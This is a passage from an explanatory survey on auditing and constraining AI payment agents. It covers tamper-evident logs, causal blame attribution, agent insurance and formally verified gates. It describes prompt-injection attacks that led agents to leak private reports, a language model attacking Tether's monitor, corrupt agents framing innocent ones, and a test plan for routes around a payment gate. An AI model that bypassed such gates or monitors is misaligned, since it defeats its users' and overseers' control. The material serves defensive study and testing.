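The text and the salt go into an ordinary database. To prove what an entry contained, the operator reveals both, and the auditor recomputes C and checks the inclusion proof. The operator can't substitute another text later, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash. Du and colleagues similarly keep private contents in a separate store and put only commitments to them in the shared ledger.

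The salt stops people from guessing payment entries. The inclusion proof for entry 3 contains h4, the hash of the refused £240 payment. Without a salt, anyone who had that proof and knew the format of the entries could hash an entry for every amount from 1p to £500 and see which one matched h4. A laptop can compute those 50,000 hashes in well under a second. A random 32-byte salt makes this infeasible. Each entry needs its own salt, because if they shared one, revealing one entry would expose the others to the same attack.

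To erase an entry, the operator deletes both its text and its salt. If it kept the salt, it could still test guesses at the text against C. C stays in the tree, so proofs about other entries still work.

The erased entry still shows that something happened at that point in the record, and how many entries came before and after it. This technique doesn't settle the legal question of whether the leftover hash counts as personal data. Erasure also has to cover backups and the copies held by every second writer. The operator can't change the model company's copies, which makes them useful as evidence but also means the operator can't erase them.

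Erasure can also cause an honest operator to be wrongly blamed. If Maya could have a signed grant erased and then complain, the operator would have nothing to show the auditor and would lose the dispute. The operator should therefore keep grants and approvals until the deadline for complaints has passed, even if it erases the related emails much sooner.

Requesting a proof can reveal what the requester is checking. Laurie and colleagues warn that a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which website its user visited. Similarly, if Maya's accountant asks the operator to prove a single entry, the operator learns which payment is in doubt. The accountant could avoid this by requesting proofs for all of the month's entries.

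### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law sets a minimum for what to record and how long to keep it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider, normally the company that develops it and puts its name on it, to keep any of these logs that it controls. The provider must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

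These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
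| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review, which gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment entered into force. The second date comes from Leaseurope, a trade federation. Papers written before July 2026 may still give the old date.

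An assistant that pays one person's invoices doesn't clearly fall into either group, so Maya may have to rely on her contract with the operator for logging terms. Even where the duties apply, neither article requires a seal or a second writer. A company could comply with logs that only its own software writes, and an outsider would have no independent account to compare them with.

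## Assigning responsibility after something goes wrong

Suppose Maya's accountant has a complete and accurate record of the run that sent £450 to the fraudster. It shows that Maya approved the payment, the operator sent the order and the bank moved the money. The loss would not have happened without all three actions, yet each party may have followed every rule. To say who was responsible, the accountant needs a definition of cause and a list of what each party was supposed to do.

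### Causes and degrees of responsibility

A simple test of responsibility for an action is whether the loss would still have happened without it. This test fails when two actions were each enough to cause the loss. Suppose Maya lets her accountant approve payments too, either approval is enough, and both approve a false invoice. The money would still have gone if only one of them had approved it, so under the test neither is responsible.

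Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation, published in 2005, handles such cases. Under the version that Halpern revised in 2015, a set of actions X caused an outcome if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome disappears when the auditor changes the actions in X, if necessary while holding some other facts W as they actually were.
2. No smaller part of X would be enough.

The two approvals together are a cause of the loss, because the money stays put only if both people refuse. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, which *AUDITA* writes as

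degree = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in each set. A party gets the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its actions. Here X has two members and W is empty, so Maya and the accountant each score one half. If the payment had needed both approvals, either refusal would have stopped it, and each would score 1. The degrees would then add up to 2, because they are not shares of a total.

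The set W is useful when there was a backup, such as a second order that the mediator would have sent if the first had failed. Cancelling the first order would not have prevented the loss, because the backup would have gone out. But the backup never went out, and if the auditor holds that fact fixed by including it in W, cancelling the first order does prevent the loss. The first order is therefore a cause, with a degree of one half.

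Künnemann and colleagues consider only rule violations as possible causes. In Halpern and Pearl's theory, a permitted action can also be a cause, so a high degree of responsibility does not imply fault.

### Asking a language model who was at fault

An easier method is to give the record to a language model and ask who caused the failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tested this on 184 records of failed runs by groups of agents. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the step where the run went wrong. *AUDITA* reports a later rerun with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, with best results of 51.1% for the agent and 33.7% for the step. Current models may do better.

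The benchmark also attributes each failure to a single agent, which may be the wrong approach. In 58.7% of its records, an agent assigned to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the benchmark's label identifies a different agent as responsible.

### How Audita traces an outcome to its causes

Audita, the system that the preprint proposes, replaces the model's opinion with a calculation. It works in five steps:

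1. Every party signs each message it sends. The message lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have. A hash tree seals the messages.
2. After a loss, someone declares the outcome to explain, such as "£450 reached an account that is not the supplier's". The software follows the citations back from that outcome to collect the messages that could have contributed.
3. It checks whether each message's stated effect occurred and fed into the outcome. It clears any message that fails this check, such as an order that the gate refused.
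4. It searches the remaining messages for causes and calculates the degrees. A missing action can also be a cause if someone had a duty to take it.
5. It reruns the events with each supposed cause removed. If the outcome doesn't become less likely by a stated margin, it drops that cause from the report.

Citations are useful evidence because they are signed admissions. If the mediator's order cites Maya's approval, the operator can't later deny that the order relied on it. But a party can also maliciously cite someone else's innocent message as its reason for doing harm.

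When messages are missing, Audita reports a range instead of a single degree of responsibility. Suppose two orders were each enough to cause a loss, and someone deletes one of them. The author of the surviving order gets a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence doesn't show whether the other order existed.

### Three assumptions and five theorems

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

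- The auditor can rerun every component exactly.
- The parties influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although the people who hold the keys may be dishonest.

The third assumption limits how finely Audita can divide responsibility in Maya's case. If the operator holds the keys of all the agents inside its mediator, their signatures identify only the operator.

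A dishonest party can make an innocent one a real cause of harm. Suppose an honest agent reads Maya's mail and correctly reports that an invoice has arrived. A corrupt payment agent sends £300 to a stranger whenever it receives such a report, cites the report as its reason, and otherwise behaves well. The theft would not have happened without the report, so the honest agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Every signature is valid, and an exact rerun confirms the result.

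By Theorem 1, this trick cannot make the honest agent culpable. Audita calls a party culpable only if it has a positive degree and broke a registered duty. Whether it broke a duty depends only on its own signed messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the information it had when it acted, not on anyone else's accusations. The honest agent followed its duties, so the auditor reports that it was involved but not at fault. The preprint acknowledges that this result is "sound by careful construction", meaning that the proof confirms that the definitions keep other people's conduct out of the finding.

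Theorem 2 provides a way to show that an innocent party was framed. Each party registers in advance a policy it is supposed to follow. If departures from those policies raised an innocent party's degree of responsibility, there is a certificate that lists a smallest set of departures that caused the increase. Anyone who can rerun the system can check the certificate by replacing those departures with the registered behaviour. For the payment agent, that means replacing its conditional theft with normal processing.

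The culprit in such a scheme need not have caused the harm. In one of Audita's simulated factories, a robot's registered policy would have sent a second vehicle through a corridor, making a collision there inevitable. The attacker holds that vehicle back, so the collision now depends on another robot's permitted route. This removes a cause of the collision but raises the innocent robot's degree from 0 to 1. The certificate can still name the attacker because it explains the increase in the degree, not the collision itself.

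Under Theorem 3, if someone deletes sealed messages that show a party's responsibility, the auditor can see that they are missing and who wrote them. The upper end of that party's range of possible responsibility cannot fall below its degree of responsibility before the deletion. Deleting evidence can therefore create doubt, but it cannot clear the party.

Theorem 4 limits what any auditor can certify from the record alone. Suppose a model follows every duty for reading invoices but honestly misreads a smudged £405 as £450, and the error causes harm. Wherever such honest errors are possible, no standard can both clear all permitted conduct and condemn every harmful wrong answer, because this case would require both verdicts. An auditor who caught exactly the wrong answers could in effect do the original task, since the verdict would reveal whether an answer was right. Outside evidence, such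 as the supplier's own copy of the invoice, can settle the matter.

Theorem 5 protects the certificate of Theorem 2 from the same kind of abuse. A dishonest party might make another party's harmless departure from its policy look like the framing. The certificate may then list the other party as involved, but it can list that party as culpable only if the departure broke a registered duty.

### What the experiments measured

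The preprint first tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and compared each method's degrees with the correct ones, where an error of 0 is perfect:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
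| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average a party's effect over many combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

These figures favour Audita because the researchers calculated the correct degrees from the definitions of causation and duty that Audita uses. A language model that names only one cause will score badly when the reference answer has two. In 138 of the 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the error if fulfilled. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

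Audita made no errors on five simulated types of robot accident, with 300 cases of each. Separate code calculated the reference answers, so this is good evidence that the software implements its definitions correctly, but weaker evidence that the definitions match what a court or an engineer would conclude. The tests on accidents with no culprit are more persuasive. Audita blamed nobody in 300 such cases, while the language models blamed someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

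The results of the simulated attacks matched the theorems. In 600 simulated incidents, dishonest parties raised an innocent party's degree to 1 every time but never made that party culpable. Forged messages had no effect when the record had signatures and seals. Without those protections, the same forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials.

Audita lost its advantage on the records from Who&When, which nobody can rerun. A reduced version of Audita that only read the record named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while three ways of prompting a language model scored 41.3%, 41.8% and 51.1%.

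Exact analysis is also limited to small incidents. It took 0.92 seconds with eight interacting messages that might be causes, and 62 seconds with 14. In a test where 31% of the coordination took place outside the recorded messages, Audita failed to assign some responsibility but didn't assign too much to anyone.

### When the auditor cannot rerun the model exactly

Maya's assistant probably uses a model on another company's servers, where the auditor can't control every source of randomness. Even on the auditor's own computer, running several requests together can change the results slightly, so Audita runs them one at a time.

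For a hosted model, the auditor has to compare frequencies. It reruns the events n times as they happened and n times with the supposed cause removed. It reports the cause only if the observed fall in the frequency of the loss is at least

δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here δ is the smallest fall that counts, and α is the accepted chance of wrongly reporting a cause. With α at 5% and 100 reruns of each kind, the observed fall must exceed δ by about 30 percentage points. Reducing this margin to 10 points requires 877 reruns of each kind, and weaker causes may still go unreported.

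The calculation also assumes that the model being rerun is the one that acted. If the company has replaced the model since January, even thousands of reruns in March would describe the new one. Audita reports how closely the rerun actions match the recorded ones, which can reveal such a change but can't restore the old model.

The weakness affects findings about causes, including the certificates of Theorem 2. The seals, the signatures and the check for broken duties don't need a rerun. An auditor could still show that the operator sent an order without an approval, even if nobody could rerun the model that proposed the order.

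### Duty, breach, causation and harm in the altered invoice

Audita organizes its findings by the four parts of a negligence claim: what each party had to do (duty), whether it failed to do it (breach), whether that failure made a difference (causation), and what the loss was (harm). It offers the findings as evidence for a court or an insurer, which would still have to decide who is liable.

Suppose the fraudster changed the account number before Maya saw the invoice. Her contract also says that the operator must hold any payment to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier. The gate released the payment without a hold, and a call would have exposed the fraud. The harm is £450, and the other findings are:

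| Party | Duty | Breach | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | keep her signing key private | no | 1 |
| Operator | hold payments to new accounts | yes | 1 |
| Bank | pay only on a signed order | no | 1 |

Maya's approval, the operator's order and the bank's transfer were each necessary for the loss, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Only the operator is culpable, because it breached the contract's duty to hold such payments. Without that duty, the auditor would find three causes and no breach. Audita can trace the false number to the fraudster's email but cannot give a verdict against him, because he has no key in the system.

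The choice of duties matters as much as the analysis of causes. In Audita's experiments, changing only the duties changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. Maya's contract has to state the duties before the loss, because afterwards each side will propose the ones that suit it.

Audita's formal definition has a gap, because it can call a party culpable even when that party's breach did not cause the harm. Suppose the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's phone, so that a call would have confirmed the false number. The missing hold would then have made no difference. But the operator also sent the order, which did cause the loss, so it still has a breach and a positive degree, and the definition would call it culpable. The gap also weakens Theorem 1, which protects only parties that broke no duty at all. A dishonest party could wait for someone to commit a trivial breach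 and then manufacture that person's involvement in a serious loss. An auditor should therefore check whether the breach itself caused the harm.

The auditor also cannot rerun Maya's decision. If her screen had warned her about the new account, she might have refused the payment, or she might have tapped "approve" anyway. Someone has to assume which she would have done, and the degree of responsibility depends on that assumption.

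Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, avoids such questions by holding anyone who can refuse an input responsible for acting on it. In his view, the agent software is responsible for carrying out the model's suggestions, its owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user is responsible for choosing the service. This approach needs no reruns, but in Maya's case it makes everyone who handled the payment responsible. Burgess adds that evidence of negligent policies could change how responsibility is divided, which brings back the question of who had which duty.

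### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some systems make a fair division of responsibility impossible. Their preprint considers groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. For example, Maya reads the assistant's reports and changes her instructions, and the assistant adapts to her changes. The preprint requires any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

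- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Each axiom has some appeal. It seems unfair to blame people for what they did not affect or could not foresee. It also seems wrong to tell a victim that everyone was responsible to a negligible degree, or that half the responsibility belongs to nobody.

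The theorem measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. One is the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the smallest loop that includes both people and agents, and let n be the number of members of that loop. The argument has three steps:

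1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can bear responsibility.
2. Nobody in the loop can predict what the autonomous agents will do, so each member's foresight, and therefore each share, is at most 1 − A.
3. The shares add up to at most n(1 − A), which is less than 1 whenever A > 1 − 1/n.

With only Maya and her assistant in the loop, the threshold is 0.5. If the assistant acts outside her approval 80% of the time and its beliefs are 75% independent of hers, A is 0.6. Each can then bear at most 40% of the responsibility, which leaves 20% with nobody. Better logs don't help unless they also make the assistant less autonomous. Requiring the shares to add up to only one half would raise the threshold to 0.75, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

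The theorem does not hold generally, so it does not rule out a mediator that gives Maya a complete division of blame for a highly autonomous agent. Its second step wrongly equates information with probability. An agent may be very independent and still be predictable. If everyone knows that an assistant overspends on 95% of days, they can foresee overspending with a probability of 0.95, however little they know about its reasons. The preprint's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary frequency in its bound on foresight, but the main result omits it, so the bound of 1 − A fails for common outcomes.

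The foreseeability axiom is a problem for rare outcomes even when no AI is involved. Suppose a careless driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does. The axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%, so nobody can be fully responsible for an unlikely accident. The preprint claims that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but its proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which isn't true in this example.

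Completeness is also optional. Audita's degrees don't have to satisfy it, because they describe how each party contributed and need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by noting that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire loss, but this lets the victim recover everything without dividing responsibility into shares. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the only requirement is that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

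All 3,000 randomly generated systems tested in the preprint behaved as predicted. But the tests calculated the shortfall from the theorem's own formula, so, according to the preprint, they check consistency and not whether the model fits real systems. The preprint also proves nothing about systems without such a loop.

If Maya's grant matches what she would approve, a gate that refuses payments outside it lowers the assistant's autonomy, which can make the theorem less relevant to her. More importantly, the theorem is about how responsibility for an outcome is divided. It doesn't affect whether the gate enforces her cap, whether the record is complete, or whether an auditor can show that the operator sent an order without a grant.

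### Paying for a breach

Even a correct verdict doesn't return Maya's money. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note that business terms published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 limited each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They propose that the operator instead set money aside before the agent starts work.

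The operator publishes a promise that software can check, such as "no payment to an account outside this list", with a fixed payout for a violation. It deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that releases the money under rules the operator can't change. After each entry in its record, the mediator signs a hash of the record and sends it to Maya's phone. Before each tool call, it also sends a signed notice of what it is about to do, so that it can't run the call and leave it out of the record.

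If Maya thinks the operator has broken the promise, she files a claim with a small deposit. The operator sends the record to an independent verifier, which checks it against the hashes and applies the rule:

| Result | Payout | Maya's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Record matches, promise broken | she receives it | returned |
| Record matches, promise kept | none | goes to the operator |
| No record within three days, or a record that doesn't match | she receives it | returned |
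| No verdict after more than ten days | none, but she can withdraw and claim again before the deadline | returned |
| Promise broken, but the reserve is too small | the contract owes it to her until money arrives | returned |

The insurance in the third row is valuable because it settles a claim when nobody can establish what happened. When evidence is missing, Audita reports more uncertainty, which doesn't help Maya pay her supplier. The insurance instead makes the operator pay for losing or altering the record. A payout doesn't mean that the agent broke the rule, and an honest operator could have to pay because of a computer crash.

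The guarantee described by Hua and colleagues holds only if the verifier is honest and the operator correctly installs the recording software at every point where the agent can act. If the operator leaves out one route to the bank, payments made by that route won't appear in the record, and the hashes will still match. A second writer, such as the bank, would still be needed to reveal those payments. The reserve can also run out. A dishonest operator could drain it by provoking violations in its own sessions and collecting the payouts before its customers do, although everyone would see the reserve disappear.

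The developers tested how often their rules detected violations in recorded runs. They also tried fuller records for two of the benchmarks, in which the agent stored facts such as the user's consent as data instead of leaving them in the conversation:

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not tested |
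| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The overall detection rate of 63.6% therefore comes mostly from AgentDojo, where the violations were successful attacks with clear targets. The customer service runs in τ³-bench are closer to ordinary disputes, and the original records revealed fewer than one in five violations there.

The rules also wrongly reported violations in 20 of 298 compliant runs, or 22 with the fuller records. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address in the request. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients. The figures for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are approximate because language models labeled those runs, and their labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

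Fees and delays are unlikely to be obstacles. Recording a session cost less than one US cent in blockchain fees, and the added delay with signed hashes and notices was below 80 milliseconds per tool call.

Whether Maya receives a payout for the £450 payment depends on what the operator promised. If it promised only that payments above £200 would have her approval, it kept its word and she gets nothing. If it promised to pay only accounts on a list that she had checked with her suppliers, it broke its promise, because the fraudster's account was not on the list. She would then receive the payout even though she approved the payment and nobody could identify the fraudster.

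## Checking the claim on running software

Suppose Maya's operator advertises its assistant as "formally verified to stay within your limits". Maya hires an assessor to find out what this means for the software that can spend her money. The assessor reads the theorem, finds out how the proof was checked, compares the proved code with the code that runs, attacks the deployment and examines the record it leaves.

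### Reading the theorem

Theorems about gates usually begin with "for every", and the assessor needs to know what follows those words. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, give a clear example. They consider agents that test a client's websites for security flaws. A contract C lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden effects, the budgets, and where the agent may send its findings. Their main theorem is

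Run_C(P) ⊨ C for every finite list P

Here P is a list of effects that the agent proposes, Run_C(P) is the part of the list that the gate lets through, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof is an induction like the one for Maya's daily cap. Because P can be any list, the theorem covers an agent that a fraudster controls.

However, P contains only the effects that reach the gate, so the theorem doesn't cover a payment through Maya's browser. David and colleagues therefore separate the derivation, which a computer has checked, from its transfer to a real deployment. The transfer depends on three obligations that their proof doesn't cover:

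- The software must describe every effect to the gate correctly.
- Every effect must reach the gate before it happens, and a refusal must stop it.
- The software must declare every flow of sensitive data that the contract is supposed to control.

Describing effects correctly can be hard, because a gate in the operating system can't read encrypted requests.

The assessor also has to compare the theorem with what Maya was promised. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that remember information between sessions. Text from websites and tools stays hidden from the main model until the user confirms it. Under its Action Integrity theorem, a value such as an account number can reach a sensitive tool such as a payment tool only if the user typed that exact value or confirmed it for that exact tool.

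The theorem doesn't guarantee authorisation because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a confirmation isn't tied to a task, a time or the other values in the call. Suppose Maya confirms a plumber's account number for one payment and the amount £450 for another. The assistant could then send £450 to the plumber, and the theorem would still hold because she had confirmed each value. The guarantee that she authorised a payment requires a signature over the whole payment.

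### Checking the proof

PunkGo's arguments are proof sketches, which give the main idea and leave out steps. A paper proof includes the steps but depends on human readers to notice mistakes. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program has verified every step.

Lean, the software that checked commit-time authorisation, is both a programming language and a proof checker. Someone writes a statement and a proof, Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. If the kernel is correct, bugs elsewhere in Lean can't make it accept an invalid proof. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write proofs about their security policy, which is reasonable because the kernel rejects any invalid step, regardless of who wrote it.

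However, Lean lets an author leave a proof out:

```
theorem daily_cap (r : Run) : paidToday r ≤ 500 := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts the statement without a proof because of the word `sorry`. Lean prints a warning, but the build succeeds, and other proofs can use `daily_cap` as if it had been proved. An assessor who knows only that the project builds could miss this.

The command `#print axioms daily_cap` lists every unproved assumption the theorem depends on. The omitted proof appears there as `sorryAx`. Most projects use a few standard mathematical axioms, which are no cause for concern. An operator could also declare "every payment goes through the gate" as an axiom. Lean would give no warning, but the axiom would appear in the list for any theorem that used it.

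According to Jiang and colleagues, building their Lean project is the verification. An assessor who wants to repeat the build must first request the files, and should also read the warnings and the list of axioms. *Agenra* includes an automatic audit that rejects omitted proofs and any axioms the project has added.

A theorem with a clean list may still not be useful. The list leaves out any assumption written into the theorem's own statement, because such an assumption isn't an axiom. A definition can also be wrong. If a programmer defined `paidToday` to always return zero, Lean would accept a complete proof that Maya's cap always holds.

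The assessor also needs to check which results have been verified by computer. For PerMIT, Lean checked Action Integrity and a theorem that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the user is shown. Both proofs cover a single user's memory. PerMIT also lets communities share memories, but the results about sharing, including all the probabilities, have only paper proofs.

### Comparing the proved code with the running code

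Lean can both prove things about a function and compile it into a program. Before each live tool call, Agenra runs compiled Lean functions that check the agent's permissions and count the attempt against its limits. Python code then calls the tool. The proofs cover many of the functions that run, although some proofs are about separate models of those functions.

Tether is for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the files, records the system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". A policy written in Lean then determines whether Tether keeps the results. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the "confidential" label moved with the copy.

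Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their policy hold for runs of any length. One is that secret data never reaches an agent that starts with none. The proofs and the running monitor use the same Lean definition of the policy, but the software that translates system calls into abstract actions has not been proved correct.

David and colleagues present a formal model rather than a working gate, so they have no running code to compare with it:

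| | Agenra | Tether | Alignment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs cover | permission checks on live calls, one call at a time | seven properties of a policy, over abstract actions | a model of a gate, for any proposed effects |
| What remains trusted | Python code, descriptions of tools, Lean's compiler | operating system, tracing, translation into actions, Lean's compiler | the whole implementation and the three obligations |
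| Measured cost | 1.3–3.0 ms for a task of 3–5 calls, against 0.8–1.5 ms in Python | no figure, but tracing slowed the experiments | none |
| Measured task success | 5 of 5 without attacks; 5 of 20 and 10 of 20 under attack, for two models | not measured; blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | none |

Under attack, agents with no guard completed just as many tasks as agents using Agenra, so Agenra's gate didn't cause its low success. In these tests, an agent had to email the public part of a private report to one person. Without a guard, attacks made one model send the private report in 15 of 20 runs and the other in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simple guard its developers wrote by hand without a proof.

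The handwritten guard was better at checking where an email's text came from. Agenra's original policy required the email to contain only public text, but didn't require that text to come from the report. When the developers replayed calls from the tests, Agenra allowed five emails with text from another source, while the handwritten guard allowed none. The developers then added the missing rule, and Agenra blocked all five. Agenra's proofs were valid before and after the change, but they couldn't show that the policy was missing a rule.

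A model can also differ from the software it describes. Agenra's developers modelled a change that raised the free quota in Dyad, a program for building apps, from five messages to ten. When they ran Dyad's own quota functions, the limits on successful messages matched the model. But Dyad returned the quota after a message failed, while the model counted the failed message against it. The same mismatch in Maya's gate would undermine the proof of her cap, since someone could falsely report that a payment had failed.

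Tether's main weakness is that no proof shows its tracing software records every action. If the software misses one, the policy check works correctly but approves an incomplete list of actions. Sistla and colleagues had a language model try to get past an early version, and 40% of its attacks succeeded. The attacks exposed gaps that proofs about abstract actions could not have revealed, such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. After three rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded.

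Tether also blocked all 344 recorded attacks in its main test, but the researchers had selected runs in which it could trace every action. That selection favours Tether in the comparison with a monitor based on a language model, which caught 91.6% of attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs in the same test. The researchers had also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so new tasks might produce more errors. The prototype can't read most encrypted web traffic, so it could not check the amount of a payment that Maya's assistant sent to her bank.

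### Attacking the deployment

The assessor should test every assumption that the proofs leave open, using a test account with a little money in it:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Have a script in the assistant's environment contact the bank directly | the connection fails |
| Have the assistant use a logged-in browser or an emailed login code | no payment reaches the bank |
| Propose two approved payments of £300 to one payee at the same moment | the gate releases only one |
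| Crash the gate during a payment | the gate releases nothing until it recovers |
| Change £180 to £80 in a sealed entry, then delete the entry | the auditor's check fails both times |
| Rebuild the whole hash tree around a false entry | the new root doesn't match the one on Maya's phone |
| Revoke the grant while an order is waiting in the queue | the bank makes no payment after the promised delay |

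The simultaneous payments test whether the gate handles one proposal at a time, as the proof of Maya's cap and many of Agenra's proofs assume. If two copies of the gate both read a total of £0, each would release £300. Agenra uses a software lock to prevent calls from overlapping, and the assessor should check that Maya's gate has an equivalent.

Each attack needs a control, in which the same payment goes through the gate with proper approval. Otherwise, a payment that failed because of a mistyped account number might look like a successful defence. The assessor should also check the bank's own list of payments, because the mediator might report a refusal after the money has gone.

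The assessor should also run each of Maya's tools and compare its actual effects with its description. In one of Agenra's experiments, the developers gave a tool a description that understated how many items it deleted. The gate checked the description and let through a deletion that nobody had declared.

The assessor has to test revocation at different moments, since a system that handles an early revocation correctly may fail when the revocation comes after the order has left the gate. The assessor measures the time from Maya's tap on her phone to the last payment at the bank. If the promised delay is ten seconds and one payment arrives after 14, the guarantee is false, regardless of the average.

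Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If an assessor makes 300 independent attempts to violate the guarantee and none succeeds, the success rate of attempts like those is below 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't cover other kinds of attempt, and a fraudster will look for one the assessor didn't make.

### Scoring the record

Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, divide auditability into five dimensions. For Maya's assistant, they lead to the following questions:

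| Dimension | Question about Maya's assistant |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Can her accountant reconstruct every payment and email? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Does the evidence include changes to the software, tools and grants, as well as individual runs? |
| Policy checkability | Does each entry contain every fact that her rules depend on? |
| Responsibility attribution | Does the evidence link each action to the person or company that authorised or sent it? |
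| Evidence integrity | Would later changes be visible to someone outside the operator? |

The assessor should score the five dimensions separately, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Nian and colleagues explain this with a proposition that if a record lacks even one field a rule depends on, it may be impossible to decide from the record whether the agent obeyed the rule.

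For example, suppose the record shows two approved payments of £300 to the stationer but doesn't include dates. The assistant kept within Maya's daily cap if it made them on different days, but exceeded it by £100 if it made them on the same day. Both histories produce the same record, so no auditor can tell which one happened, even if the record is sealed.

The assessor can find such gaps by going through Maya's grant one rule at a time and listing the facts needed to check each rule. Checking the daily cap requires the payee, amount, date and outcome of each payment. Checking the approval rule requires the signed approval and the exact payment it covers. Checking revocation requires the times when the gate received Maya's message and when the bank paid.

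Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects. They take this as evidence that many systems lack even the basic security that auditability requires. The evidence is indirect, because a project can have many security flaws and still keep detailed logs. They also found that checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which Maya would not notice when paying an invoice.

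### An assessment of Maya's assistant

Suppose the operator has used the strongest designs for payments. Maya's phone signs grants and approvals that include the account number, the bank keeps signed orders, and her phone stores each new root of the hash tree. Verified Lean code checks her limits. The assistant also fills in forms on suppliers' websites, and only the mediator records those. In this hypothetical case, the system passes every test, and the assessor reaches these verdicts:

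| Guarantee | Evidence | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | machine-checked proof of the limits; attempts to bypass the gate failed | no undiscovered route to the bank | tested |
| Recording | each payment on the bank's list has its own entry; no second account of web forms | bank's list is complete | tested for payments, merely claimed for web forms |
| Tamper evidence | proof based on the hash function; altered entries failed the check | Maya's phone keeps the roots; nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | proved for sealed entries |
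| Attribution | paper proof of the auditor's procedure | bank and operator receive the auditor's requests; nobody can forge a signature | proved for payments without a grant, merely claimed for other breaches |
| No false blame | the same paper proof | honest parties keep their keys private and their documents safe; Maya's phone shows what she signs | proved for payments without a grant |
| Revocation | payments stopped within ten seconds in every test | network and bank are no slower than in the tests | tested |

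The assessor writes "proved" only if the conclusion follows from the assumptions in the table, however the operator's software behaves. Authorisation doesn't qualify, even though Lean has checked the rules, because the assessor could have missed a route around the gate that the operator left open.

Tamper evidence, attribution and no false blame qualify for the cases listed, because they depend on the root on Maya's phone and her signature, which the operator can't forge. So with this operator, Maya has proof that she can establish who was at fault for an unauthorised payment, but only test results to suggest that such a payment won't happen.

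Something "merely claimed" may still be true. The mediator may record every web form accurately, but the assessor has no independent account to compare with its record. An outside proxy for web forms and signed receipts for revocations would give the assessor more evidence.

These verdicts apply to one version of the system, and a small change to the rules can have surprising effects. Suppose the gate has two permissions and uses the first one that fits. The first allows a single payment to the printer, and the second a single payment to the stationer. To loosen the rules, the operator extends the first permission to cover the stationer too. If the assistant then pays the stationer first, the gate uses up the extended permission, and the printer can no longer be paid. The assistant can also now pay the stationer twice.

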